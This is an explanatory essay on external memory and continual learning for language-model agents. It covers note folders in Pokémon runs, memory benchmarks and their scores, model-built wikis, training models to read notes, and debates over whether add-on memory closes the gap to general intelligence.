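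Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its history filled. Very long prompts can't have caused the models to stop, because 30,000 tokens is a small part of their context windows, which ranged from 100,000 to two million tokens. However, three of the Gemini models stopped within a week of filling their history, and losing old messages may have contributed. According to *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a larger vending test, Andon Labs has since extended its own test to a full simulated year and added a version in which several agents compete.

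### Ten files and four badges

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) compares older and newer Claude models on tasks that span many sessions. One of them is *Pokémon Red*, a game in which the player travels between towns, trains creatures and wins up to eight badges. Each model had a folder it could read from and write to. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the experiments, describes the folders' contents after about 10,000 steps.

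Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, had earned one badge and had 413 files in 225 folders. It had made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more effort reading and tidying them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without moving its character.

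Fable 5 had ten files of notes and four badges. It left out anything the game displays on every turn, such as the player's money and position, and kept what it would otherwise have had to work out again. A file called `global.md` held its current goals, a plan for the next gym battle and its own rules for using the folder. The other nine files, in two folders, covered routes between places and how the game works.

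At least one note in the smaller folder was poorly supported. After seven Poké Balls had failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the next throw. It saved the new timing as a rule for any catch that fails more than three times. Catching depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the timing helped.

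Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes on its current goal and next steps, revised them as it played, and finished the game. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 has finished it too, working only from screenshots.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from better notes, since Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have played better with the same notes. Separating the effect of the notes from that of the model would require giving Sonnet 3.7 the folder that Fable 5 wrote. Results also vary between runs. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a forum post about an Anthropic employee's 2025 livestream, describes a run in which Sonnet 3.7 won two badges.

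Newer models may also recall published guides to the game better. In *The Brave Wanderer*, a blogger who ran Fable 5 on the remake *Pokémon FireRed* reports that it wrote down an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game had shown it. Facts like that come from the model's weights, and a model whose weights already contain the route has less to write down.

### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

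A database with made-up conventions is a fairer test, because no model can have learned them in training. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes one among six tasks meant to measure whether a system improves with experience. The database holds Amazon product reviews, and its tables and columns have unhelpful names. One table is called `g2_reviews`, and a column called `vrf` records whether a review is verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other product groups.

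The agent answers 40 questions in a row. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused, so an agent that needs three queries scores 0.8. An agent that has learned the conventions can answer after very few queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong.

A high reward alone doesn't show learning, since a strong model may do well on every question from scratch. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every question. They divide the difference by the improvement that was still possible:

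$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{experience}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward and *r*<sub>max</sub> the highest average a system could reach.

In Anthropic's version, each question opens a new session, and only the folder of notes carries over. After answering, the model receives the correct answer and can write a note for later. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a summary by 박정환 (2026) on a Korean programming forum, lists the average rewards for the newer models. The last row comes from Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026).

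| Model | No memory | With the folder | With the folder and explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | |
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | |
| An older model | | 0.364 | 0.641 |

If Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly, its scores correspond to about 5.2 queries per question without memory and 2.4 with it. Taking 1 as the maximum normalised score, memory raised its score by 0.183 out of a possible 0.345, or 53%. Opus 5 started lower and achieved about 59% of its possible gain.

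Lorica doesn't name the older model or the scale. The model is probably Sonnet 4.6 on this same task, because 机器之心 reports that explicit instructions nearly doubled that model's score. If the scales match, the older model needed a folder and careful instructions to reach 0.641, while Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher with no memory. In that case, the newer model worked out the database's conventions again for each question about as well as the older one used its notes. The folder still raised Opus 5.5's score by another 0.18.

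### From guesses to tested rules

The notes help explain the scores. To learn from a wrong answer, a model has to record the failure, guess at the cause, test the guess and turn the result into a rule for later questions. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6 got only as far as guessing, and its scattered files each listed a few suspicions it had never checked. Opus 4.7 combined its notes in one reference document and began to mark which facts it had confirmed. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed once the grader had accepted them, and wrote corrections for the others.

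Opus 5 was the first to complete all the steps. Most of its entries contained a rule, the reason for believing it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about traps in the data. A later session can tell how far to rely on such an entry, which it couldn't do with a bare guess.

Sonnet 4.6 also often didn't open the folder. Without a reminder, it read its notes less than half the time before answering, whereas Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. Letta, which sells memory software, has seen the same difference in its own tests, where weaker models tend to answer immediately from the prompt and stronger ones look for stored context first. The instructions that helped the older model so much told it to read the files and then to test its guesses explicitly.

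Detailed rules were less useful to the stronger models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only needed to be told that a folder was available. When Anthropic added a rule to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. One likely reason is that a list of failures leaves out the queries that worked, which a later session could reuse. The simple agent that Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues studied had the opposite problem, since it stored only successes.

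### Notes compared with the full history

These scores compare using notes with starting fresh, which is an easy baseline to beat. Asawa and colleagues also tested a harder baseline, keeping the whole record of earlier questions in the prompt, on all six of their tasks. Those tasks also include forecasting disease outbreaks, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
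|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, one long conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad the model rewrites at each turn | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each question | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
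| Notepad the model rewrites at each turn | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The researchers concluded that keeping the full history outperforms systems built to manage memory. Their figures clearly support this for the notepad and the playbook with GPT-5.4, even with a margin of error of nine points either way on the full-history score. But Mem0 matched the full history in gain at about the same cost, and its final reward was lower by less than the margin of error. Snorkel AI, which works on data for training and testing AI, helped fund the benchmark and employs several of the researchers.

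Their examples of failure resemble the notes of Sonnet 4.6. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. The sequences are also fairly short, at 40 questions for the database and 90 for the longest task, which favours the full-history method.

On the database task alone, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 43.6%. This cannot be compared directly with the 53% calculated above for Opus 5.5, because the two set-ups differ too much.

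### A Pokémon Center on the wrong side of the mountain

A model writes most notes before it can check whether they are right. In offline review, which Anthropic and others call dreaming, a model reads the notes alongside the original transcripts between sessions, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates and reorganises the rest. Letta's sleep-time compute is a similar idea.

The clearest example comes from Mount Moon, a cave in *Pokémon Red* that the player enters from the west and leaves on the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road they came by. A Claude model was using the nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, as a landmark, but recorded it as east of the mountain when it is on the west side.

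When the model next left the Center, it therefore assumed it had already crossed the mountain and recorded Mount Moon as finished. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so it concluded that it had walked too far west from the far side. The fall was a clear sign of the error, but because of the false note, the model took it as consistent with having crossed.

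Anthropic then continued the game from that folder in two ways. In one, the model kept its notes as they were. It fell off the ledge three times and wrote that it should stop instead of looping again. After an automatic reply to continue, it went back to an earlier town for supplies, but it never reached Cerulean City, the next town beyond the mountain. In the other, an offline review compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. The model then walked straight back to Mount Moon and went on to Cerulean City.

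This is only one pair of runs, although the transcripts clearly show what went wrong. The review worked because the transcripts contained the right answer. GPT-4 also needed this kind of outside signal to correct itself. If the earlier screens had never shown where the Center was, the model would have had nothing to check its note against. Rewriting notes repeatedly can also make them worse, as Zhang found with GPT-5.4.

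### Wikis written by models

An offline review can also create new kinds of notes. Claude models have built wikis of linked pages, each collecting what the files contain on one subject. Anthropic tested this on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The collection has about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 420 times.

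Over up to 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and linked pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the original files. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the company and graded the answers against lists of criteria.

| What the model could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
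| Search and wiki | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than ordinary search. The two worked best together, and adding the wiki to search saved about 20,000 tokens per question, presumably because it pointed the model towards the right files. But building the wiki took many tokens. If each session used a million, a made-up figure, the wiki would have to be used for 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as it took to build. A company might still accept that for better answers. The eight-point gain is a rough estimate because it comes from only 25 questions.

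The benefit of a wiki depends on how widely the facts are scattered. In a legal test with 24 questions about company mergers, more than half required information from several documents, and many called for arithmetic or judgement. A model with a wiki met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for a model with search alone. In another legal task, a search could usually find each required fact in a single file, and the wiki made no clear difference.

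In a third task, the model turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, 1.77 times the size. It had copied and expanded the details without condensing anything, so reading the whole wiki would have taken longer than reading the documents.

A different problem arose when several agents working on a simulated company purchase recorded contract terms in one shared table at the same time and overwrote one another's entries. A report based on that wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts the graders wanted. Claude then reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki, so that a single agent wrote the page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. According to Lorica, the new version captured all 57. Because the revision was based on mistakes in the same task, the perfect score doesn't show how well the new instructions would work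 on other contracts. The word-for-word quotations probably helped, as they did for LightMem.

### Getting the right note into the prompt

A wiki or folder helps the model only if the relevant line reaches the prompt. One solution is to load a short file at the start of every session. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of `MEMORY.md`, which serves as an index to the other notes. Each line loaded uses tokens in every session, and a wrong line can mislead the model each time. Offline review can keep the file short by moving details to other files and linking to them.

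When software rather than the model chooses which notes to use, it can miss the relevant ones. Lorica describes an agent tested on Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which some puzzles return later. The agent had stored a rule for every returning puzzle. Before each puzzle, its scaffold selected six entries from the store, but the right rule was among them on only 40 of 154 occasions, or 26%. The AI company Unify hosts Continual-ARC on its own website, so these are a company's results on a test it promotes.

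Testing an agent on returning puzzles also doesn't show whether it has become better at new ones. To improve performance on unseen puzzles, the Continual-ARC researchers changed the weights of a small nine-billion-parameter model, using guidance from a stronger model. With two users sharing the learner, its success rate rose from about 18% to 62%. Part of that gain came from the model learning to operate the scaffold.

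AgentCL (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question using controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL tests whether an agent can combine what it learned on different earlier tasks, which is harder than recalling a rule for a puzzle it has seen before. Some of AgentCL's researchers also created HippoRAG, the graph-based memory system, so they have a stake in how such systems are judged.

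### Training a model to read notes

The memory company Engram combined notes with training more directly in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). One agent built a set of notes with Claude models, and a second, smaller model learned to use them but never wrote any. Reinforcement learning rewarded the second model for correct answers and penalized it for the cost of reaching them. The notes, the prompt and the scaffold stayed the same throughout, so any improvement had to come from the change in weights.

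Engram used three collections of documents: a fictional law firm's files, totaling about 100 million tokens, the data warehouse of a fictional office-supplies business, and Engram's own internal workspace. Tasks included finding the law firm's antitrust matters that had received regulatory clearance and tracing how the goals of Engram's own teams had changed. In Engram's invented example of the method, a new engineer asks which of two sets of setup instructions is current. The model uses the notes to identify the newer document, then opens that document for the actual commands. Training made the model better at choosing which notes to read and when to go back to the sources.

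Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model with the same notes and an optimised prompt. According to Engram, the trained models also outperformed larger commercial models that had the notes, and training cost 5% to 30% as much as writing the notes. The law firm and the internal workspace used Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough for a company to run on its own hardware.

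The trained model still beat the untrained version after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. If it had only memorised them, the gain should have disappeared as they changed. This suggests that the model had learned how to use notes, and that a company would not have to retrain it every time someone updated a page.

Engram has a stake in the result, and it designed the notes, ran the training and supplied one of the three collections. The test questions were new to the model but concerned the same collections as the training questions. A tougher test would give the trained model a different company's folder, written by someone else, and compare its performance on the first day with an untrained model's.

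## Does external memory close the gap to general intelligence?

Engram's model improved because training changed its weights. Most builders add only a store and leave the weights unchanged. Whether that could be enough for general intelligence depends on what else the model lacks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To identify what models lack, it scores them on ten abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people.

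### GPT-4's score with and without a store

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
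| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The storage tests include recalling a grocery list, summarising the ending of a novel draft from yesterday, and formatting a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week. A perfect external memory might earn GPT-4 all 10 storage points. It might also recover the 4 points GPT-4 lost for making up facts, if the model could look them up, and the 1 point it lost on reading, partly because long documents didn't fit in its context window. That would bring GPT-4 to 42 points. Of the 58 still missing, 45 are for reasoning, working memory, sight, hearing and speed.

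This estimate assumes that a store helps only with memory. But GPT-4 also reasoned better about Blickets when it had a table of results, so a store may also add some of the points for reasoning. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 71.

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not award most of these points. They call retrieval from a database and very long context windows "capability contortions", meaning that a strength in one area covers up a weakness in another. In their view, retrieval is no substitute for an integrated memory that lets a model learn from its own experience. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

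GPT-5's zero shows how strict they are. When they published it, ChatGPT could already draw on a user's earlier chats and could plausibly have recalled a grocery list. But they also write that anyone can grade a system by hand and that graders may reach different totals. A grader who counts the scaffold as part of the system should give a good memory service some credit, while one who counts only the model can't credit any outside store, however well it works.

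Weighting the ten abilities equally is another choice. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, fixing the abilities in advance prevents a system from passing on a favourable selection of tests. But the theory behind the abilities doesn't determine how to adapt the tests for AI or how much each should count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an older list of the theory's abilities, in which storing and retrieving long-term memories are a single item. Merging these two abilities and weighting the resulting nine equally gives GPT-4 a score of 28% and GPT-5 a score of 61%, so merging them makes little difference.

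How the scores are combined makes much more difference. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets excellent results in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would give both models zero because each scores zero in at least one area. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

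GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its total is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would score. It already had full marks in mathematics, so a newer model could raise the total only through the other abilities, of which storage has the most points left to gain.

### Herd's case for add-on memory

Seth Herd, who had studied decision-making in the brain for about twenty years, made an early case for adding a language model's missing abilities from outside the model in the 2023 post *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. Herd compared a bare language model to a person with excellent automatic language but no episodic memory and no executive function. Executive function is how the brain directs its own thinking, such as by choosing a goal, noticing that a step has failed, or deciding to stop and think. Auto-GPT already had rough versions of both episodic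 memory and executive function, and Herd expected each to make the other more useful.

One of his examples is an agent that fails to order a hairbrush. If it searches its memory for "hairbrush", it may find nothing helpful. With some executive function, it would first make a separate model call to work out which part of the task had gone wrong. If the order didn't go through, it could look for earlier purchases on similar websites. If it never found a hairbrush, it could look for times when a shop had used another name for one. The executive function improves the query without changing the memory or the search method.

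Herd also suggested getting agents out of loops by simply asking the model, "does the recent past seem repetitive to you?" He expected people to try such things within weeks but didn't expect highly functional versions that soon.

He thought, however, that adding these abilities to the models of 2023 would probably not be enough to produce a dangerously capable AI, though it would bring one closer. He also warned that calls to the best models would stay slow and expensive, and that larger models might supersede the approach.

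*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compared a model without memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions. But even data entry has common errors and odd cases that other workers learn over time, and someone would have to write all of these down in advance. Herd thought existing tools could fix this without a breakthrough, since scaffolds could manage the context window, retrieve stored text, or fine-tune the model on what it had learned.

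Yet Herd knew of no agent that used such tools to direct its own learning. People still decided what the agents should remember, which Herd put down to the agents not being competent enough to do it themselves. The tests with notes folders support him, since newer Claude models managed their own notes far better than older ones did. The obstacle Herd described in April 2025 had become much smaller by November 2026, mainly because the models improved, while the store was still just a folder of files.

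### A language model as the processor of a computer

A mathematical result also seems to favour external memory. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) proved that an existing language model with external memory can, in principle, carry out any computation.

Without an external store, a model that accepts prompts only up to a fixed length and always gives the same reply to the same prompt can receive and return only finitely many things. Computer scientists call such a system a finite automaton, and there are simple problems that no finite automaton can solve for inputs of every length. A Turing machine adds an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol. At each step, the machine reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right and changes its internal state according to a fixed table. With the right starting tape,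 a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, and so run any program.

Schuurmans used a language model as the processor and a dictionary of named values as the memory. The dictionary holds the tape, with each cell stored under its number. It also holds the current position, called `i`, and a set of prompts that serve as the program's instructions. The prompt to use next is stored under the name `op`. The software repeats these steps:

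1. Fetch the prompt stored under `op`, or stop if the value is "halt".
2. Fill in the prompt's placeholders with stored values, including the symbol in the current cell.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
4. Find any assignments in the reply, such as a new symbol for the cell, a new position or a new value for `op`, and store them.

The software does only simple text matching, addition and subtraction, to rule out the objection that it does the real computing. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. Schuurmans chose a very small universal machine with 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1, and wrote one prompt for each state. Each prompt also includes worked examples, because the model needed them to understand the notation.

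Suppose the machine is in state A at cell 42, and cells 42, 43 and 44 contain 0, 0 and 1. The first four steps are:

| Step | Prompt | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next cell | Next prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 42 | 0 | 0 | 43 | B |
| 2 | B | 43 | 0 | 1 | 44 | C |
| 3 | C | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 | E |
| 4 | E | 43 | 1 | 1 | 42 | D |

In step 4, the model receives the 1 that it wrote in step 2. It has no other trace of that step, since each call starts with an empty window.

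Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but the machine does the same thing in state F whichever symbol it reads, so there are only 29 different prompts. With random variation turned off, Schuurmans ran the model on all 29, and it gave the right reply every time. The machine never uses any other prompt, so it will follow the table correctly for as long as it runs.

### Why the proof doesn't settle the matter

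The proof does refute one form of the objection to frozen weights, the claim that they make learning impossible in principle. A laptop's processor doesn't change when it runs a program that learns from data, because the learning is stored in memory. In the same way, a language model with frozen weights and a large enough store could run any learning program.

But the model contributed very little here. In each step it compared a digit with 1 and returned one of two ready-made strings, so a lookup table with 29 entries could have replaced the 540-billion-parameter model. Schuurmans wrote the program himself, whereas a model learning a new job has to work out what to store and how to use it later. The proof gives no reason to think a model can do that.

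It also says nothing about reliability on ordinary tasks. Schuurmans called the model's behaviour "brittle". Some other models failed, the prompts had to be very terse, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". He could guarantee success only because he could check every possible prompt. Nobody can list every prompt that an office assistant will receive. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and can't be repaired, the chance of *n* correct steps in a row is

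$$p^n,\qquad\text{for example }0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

After 10,000 steps, the chance is about one in 22,000. The simulation would also be extremely slow, because small universal machines need a great many steps to do simple things. At one second per call, a million steps would take more than 11 days.

A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), showed that a language model can be computationally universal without external memory if it can keep generating text without limit. The model uses the text as a queue, reading old symbols from one end and adding new ones at the other. The reasons for adding external memory are therefore practical.

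### The broken cable box

In 2023, Steve Newman took the opposite view to Herd. He argued in *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* (Second Thoughts) that long-term memory must be part of a model's architecture and training. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model find relevant words in its context window, works so well because designers built it into the model and trained the two together. Newman thought long-term memory would need something similar.

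His main example is a person whose cable box has stopped working. A technician will come tomorrow between two and four, so somebody has to be at home. While planning this, the person remembers that the last technician had trouble parking, and asks his wife to take the car to work to free up their space. Nobody asked about parking, but the memory came up through a chain of associations: a technician will come, probably by car, and will need somewhere to park.

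A vector search for "technician visit" would probably find the note about parking. But it might rank a note that the last technician was named Chip just as highly, since both are about the same visit. Newman doubted that similarity between embeddings could separate the useful memory from the useless one. This gets harder as the store grows, because finding a few facts among several million requires a search about a thousand times as selective as finding them among several thousand.

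He also complained that entries in the vector databases of the time were not linked, and that the model could not edit or delete them. If a chatbot saved "note to self: do X" and later "X is now done", both notes would stay forever, and it could never get a clean list of unfinished tasks. The model also had to read each retrieved entry as ordinary text, which Newman compared to having an assistant read your memories aloud one word at a time.

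Developers have since dealt with several of these complaints without changing the architecture. Zep and A-MEM link their entries, and a Claude model can tick off a task in a file by replacing one line. Newman had considered this kind of solution. He thought a model could manage an ordinary database through tools, but only after a major advance in training, because it would have to know which command to issue at any moment. Later models did receive much more training in tool use, so he was fairly accurate about what was missing, even though the memory stayed outside the model.

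Getting the right memory at the right time is still difficult. The agent that worked on returning puzzles had stored every rule it needed but received the right one only about a quarter of the time. A model can improve its chances by searching the store with several questions, such as "What went wrong at earlier repair visits?", but it first has to come up with them. Herd's hairbrush example shows the same weakness, and Herd and Newman disagree mostly about whether better questions can fix it.

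One of Newman's footnotes suggests that building knowledge into the model doesn't remove the problem either, because the model can fail to use that knowledge when the prompt doesn't bring it up. A Microsoft researcher gave a language model some monthly sales figures that were flat apart from a rise in December, and said that the shop had run an advertisement early that month. The model attributed the rise to the advertisement. It had surely learned that people buy more in December, but it didn't use that fact.

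### What frozen weights rule out

In a comment on Herd's 2025 post, Noosphere89 gave a stronger version of the objection, summarising an argument by the writer Gwern that most of the strange weaknesses of language models come from their frozen weights. On this view, people keep learning while they work, and all but the simplest tasks require this. A model can learn from examples in its prompt, but Noosphere89 considered that far too weak to compensate.

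Herd replied that this was the argument he had been trying to make. He agreed that missing memory was probably the main reason for the weaknesses, and blamed the rest on poor skill at managing long trains of thought. But he disagreed about the remedy, because he thinks external memory and occasional fine-tuning can provide enough lasting learning.

OpenAI had just given ChatGPT access to earlier chats, which allowed a rough test. Gwern looked at users' reports in the same comments and concluded that OpenAI was retrieving text and summarising the user, without changing any weights. ChatGPT's recall of a detail from another session was all-or-nothing, and it seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time, whereas fine-tuning would more likely have produced vague recall of many. The evidence on whether the feature helped consists of personal impressions. Gwern hadn't noticed any clear, large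 benefit, while another commenter found that ChatGPT seemed more intelligent as its file of saved memories grew.

Companies have a practical reason to keep one set of weights for everyone. A third commenter pointed out that a version tuned for one user has to stay on the machine that holds it, so the company can't send that user's requests to whichever machine is idle. Fine-tuning also takes time and can damage what the model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Herd wrote that newer methods had almost eliminated this problem, which is a strong claim given that few products then used fine-tuning for everyday memory.

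Some companies want to change the weights anyway. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders say they aim to put a team's knowledge directly into the model, so that it is as familiar with the company as an employee of several years. Yet in Engram's experiment, the facts stayed in notes, and training only improved the model's use of them. This division makes sense because a fact like Maya's address changes and has to be easy to correct, while skill in searching is useful whatever the notes contain.

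The hard cases are skills that people can't easily put into words. A one-line note can record that prices are in cents for electronics, but even a long list of examples may convey only part of an editor's sense of when an interview becomes dull.

### Patel, Amodei and the video editor

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put continual learning at the centre of a wider dispute. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called it "a huge bottleneck". In his own summary, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued that language models lacked some fundamental abilities, which made it hard to get humanlike work out of them. He thought big companies were holding back from using them for this reason, not out of stodginess.

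The newsletter Interconnects replied that continual learning, as Patel described it, was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". It argued that a model given all of a writer's posts, tagged by topic and performance, could easily suggest improvements. The author expected better management of such information in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. This position is close to Herd's but relies more on long context windows and reasoning models than on a separate memory.

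Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He suggested that if a humanlike learner were close, there would be little point in training these skills in advance, since it could pick them up on the job. The spending is weaker evidence than he implies. A company that expected such a learner soon might still pay for the training, because a model that already knows Excel is useful today and would also learn the rest of a job faster.

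Two other guests on the Dwarkesh Podcast were also cautious that autumn. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was still a decade away. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If Sutskever is right, a model with a perfect record of past work would still fall short of people, because it would draw poorer conclusions from the same experience.

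In February 2026, Patel raised the problem with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job on a task such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, but he had no lasting way to help it improve. He asked when a model would match an editor with six months' experience.

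Amodei answered that a capable model could get the same knowledge by looking for it. It could watch the earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them, study the edit history and question the staff. It would need to be very good at operating a computer. Models' scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in about 15 months. Amodei also pointed to programming, where some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code and few people complained that the model hadn't spent a year at the company.

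Patel replied that programming is a special case, since the codebase is an external memory and most jobs have nothing like it. Amodei took this as support for his own view, arguing that if a model can read the code and then do what a new employee needs six months to learn, the context window was enough.

Both are right about the codebase, but how much of their work people write down in other jobs is an empirical question. A video editor's past cuts are on record, mostly without the reasons for them. An agent could write its own notes on each correction it receives, which would give the job some of the external memory that Patel says it lacks. A company could test fairly easily whether such notes can capture the taste an editor develops over six months, by comparing an agent that has its notes with the same agent without them.

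A context window alone would probably be too small to hold six months of learning. Amodei said that a million tokens could be "days of human learning". If that means one working week, six months would take about 26 million tokens, 13 times the two-million-token window of Grok 4.20. Amodei considers longer windows an engineering problem, and he suggested that models do badly on long texts when developers train them on shorter ones.

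He said learning within the context window is like learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He thought that this, together with ordinary training, might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. His hunch, at about 50/50, was that an AI as good as Patel's experienced editor would take one to three years.

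Ten months later, the evidence is mixed. Newer models clearly improve across a series of related tasks when they can keep notes, but the published tests cover dozens of questions or one long game, far less than six months in a job. Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between clean tests and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are still odd experiments, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop managed by AIs.

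### Scaffolds measured in training compute

If a scaffold and a better model can both raise the same score, it helps to have a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with an improvement such as a scaffold, and a model without it would need compute *C′* to reach the same score. Then

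$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that a technique improves performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' results and ran no experiments themselves. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5.

For memory, they used a 2021 method that adds retrieval to an already trained model. The model looks up passages similar to the text it is predicting and uses them to predict what comes next. The gain depended heavily on the test:

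| Test | Smaller model with retrieval beat | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 1.5 billion parameters with 172 million | 8 |
| C4 (web text) | 7.5 billion parameters with 425 million | 17 |
| Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles) | 7.5 billion parameters with 172 million | 43 |
| Curation Corpus and LAMBADA | No clear advantage | about 1 |

Adding retrieval took less than 3.3% of the original training compute and increased the compute needed to run the model by less than 10%. A 43-fold gain on one set of articles doesn't make a model as capable as one trained with 43 times the compute, because training on more data improves many abilities at once, while retrieval mainly helps where the stored text contains something useful. The method also adds weights that process the retrieved passages, so it is closer to what Newman wanted than to a folder of notes.

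For agents, Davidson and colleagues relied mostly on LATS, which searches through many possible programs and includes reflections on its failures. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with only a few examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. However, LATS used about 80 times as much computing per problem. In later experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, simple retries did about as well, which suggests that much of the gain came from more attempts.

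The measure doesn't work for some agents. A bare language model can't play Minecraft, so no amount of training compute gives a score to compare with Voyager's. Davidson and colleagues expected scaffolds to matter most for tasks like this, which have many parts, involve trial and error, or require an agent to store and retrieve memories.

Anthropic's 2026 test on the unfamiliar database gives a more recent comparison, though not in units of compute. Better models could probably do much of what an older model had needed its scaffold for, but the notes were still useful. In general, a newer model can plan and check its answers without a scaffold. It still can't infer from its training what a user said last March, and it has to spend time rediscovering anything it learned yesterday and didn't save.

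### The forecasts of 2023

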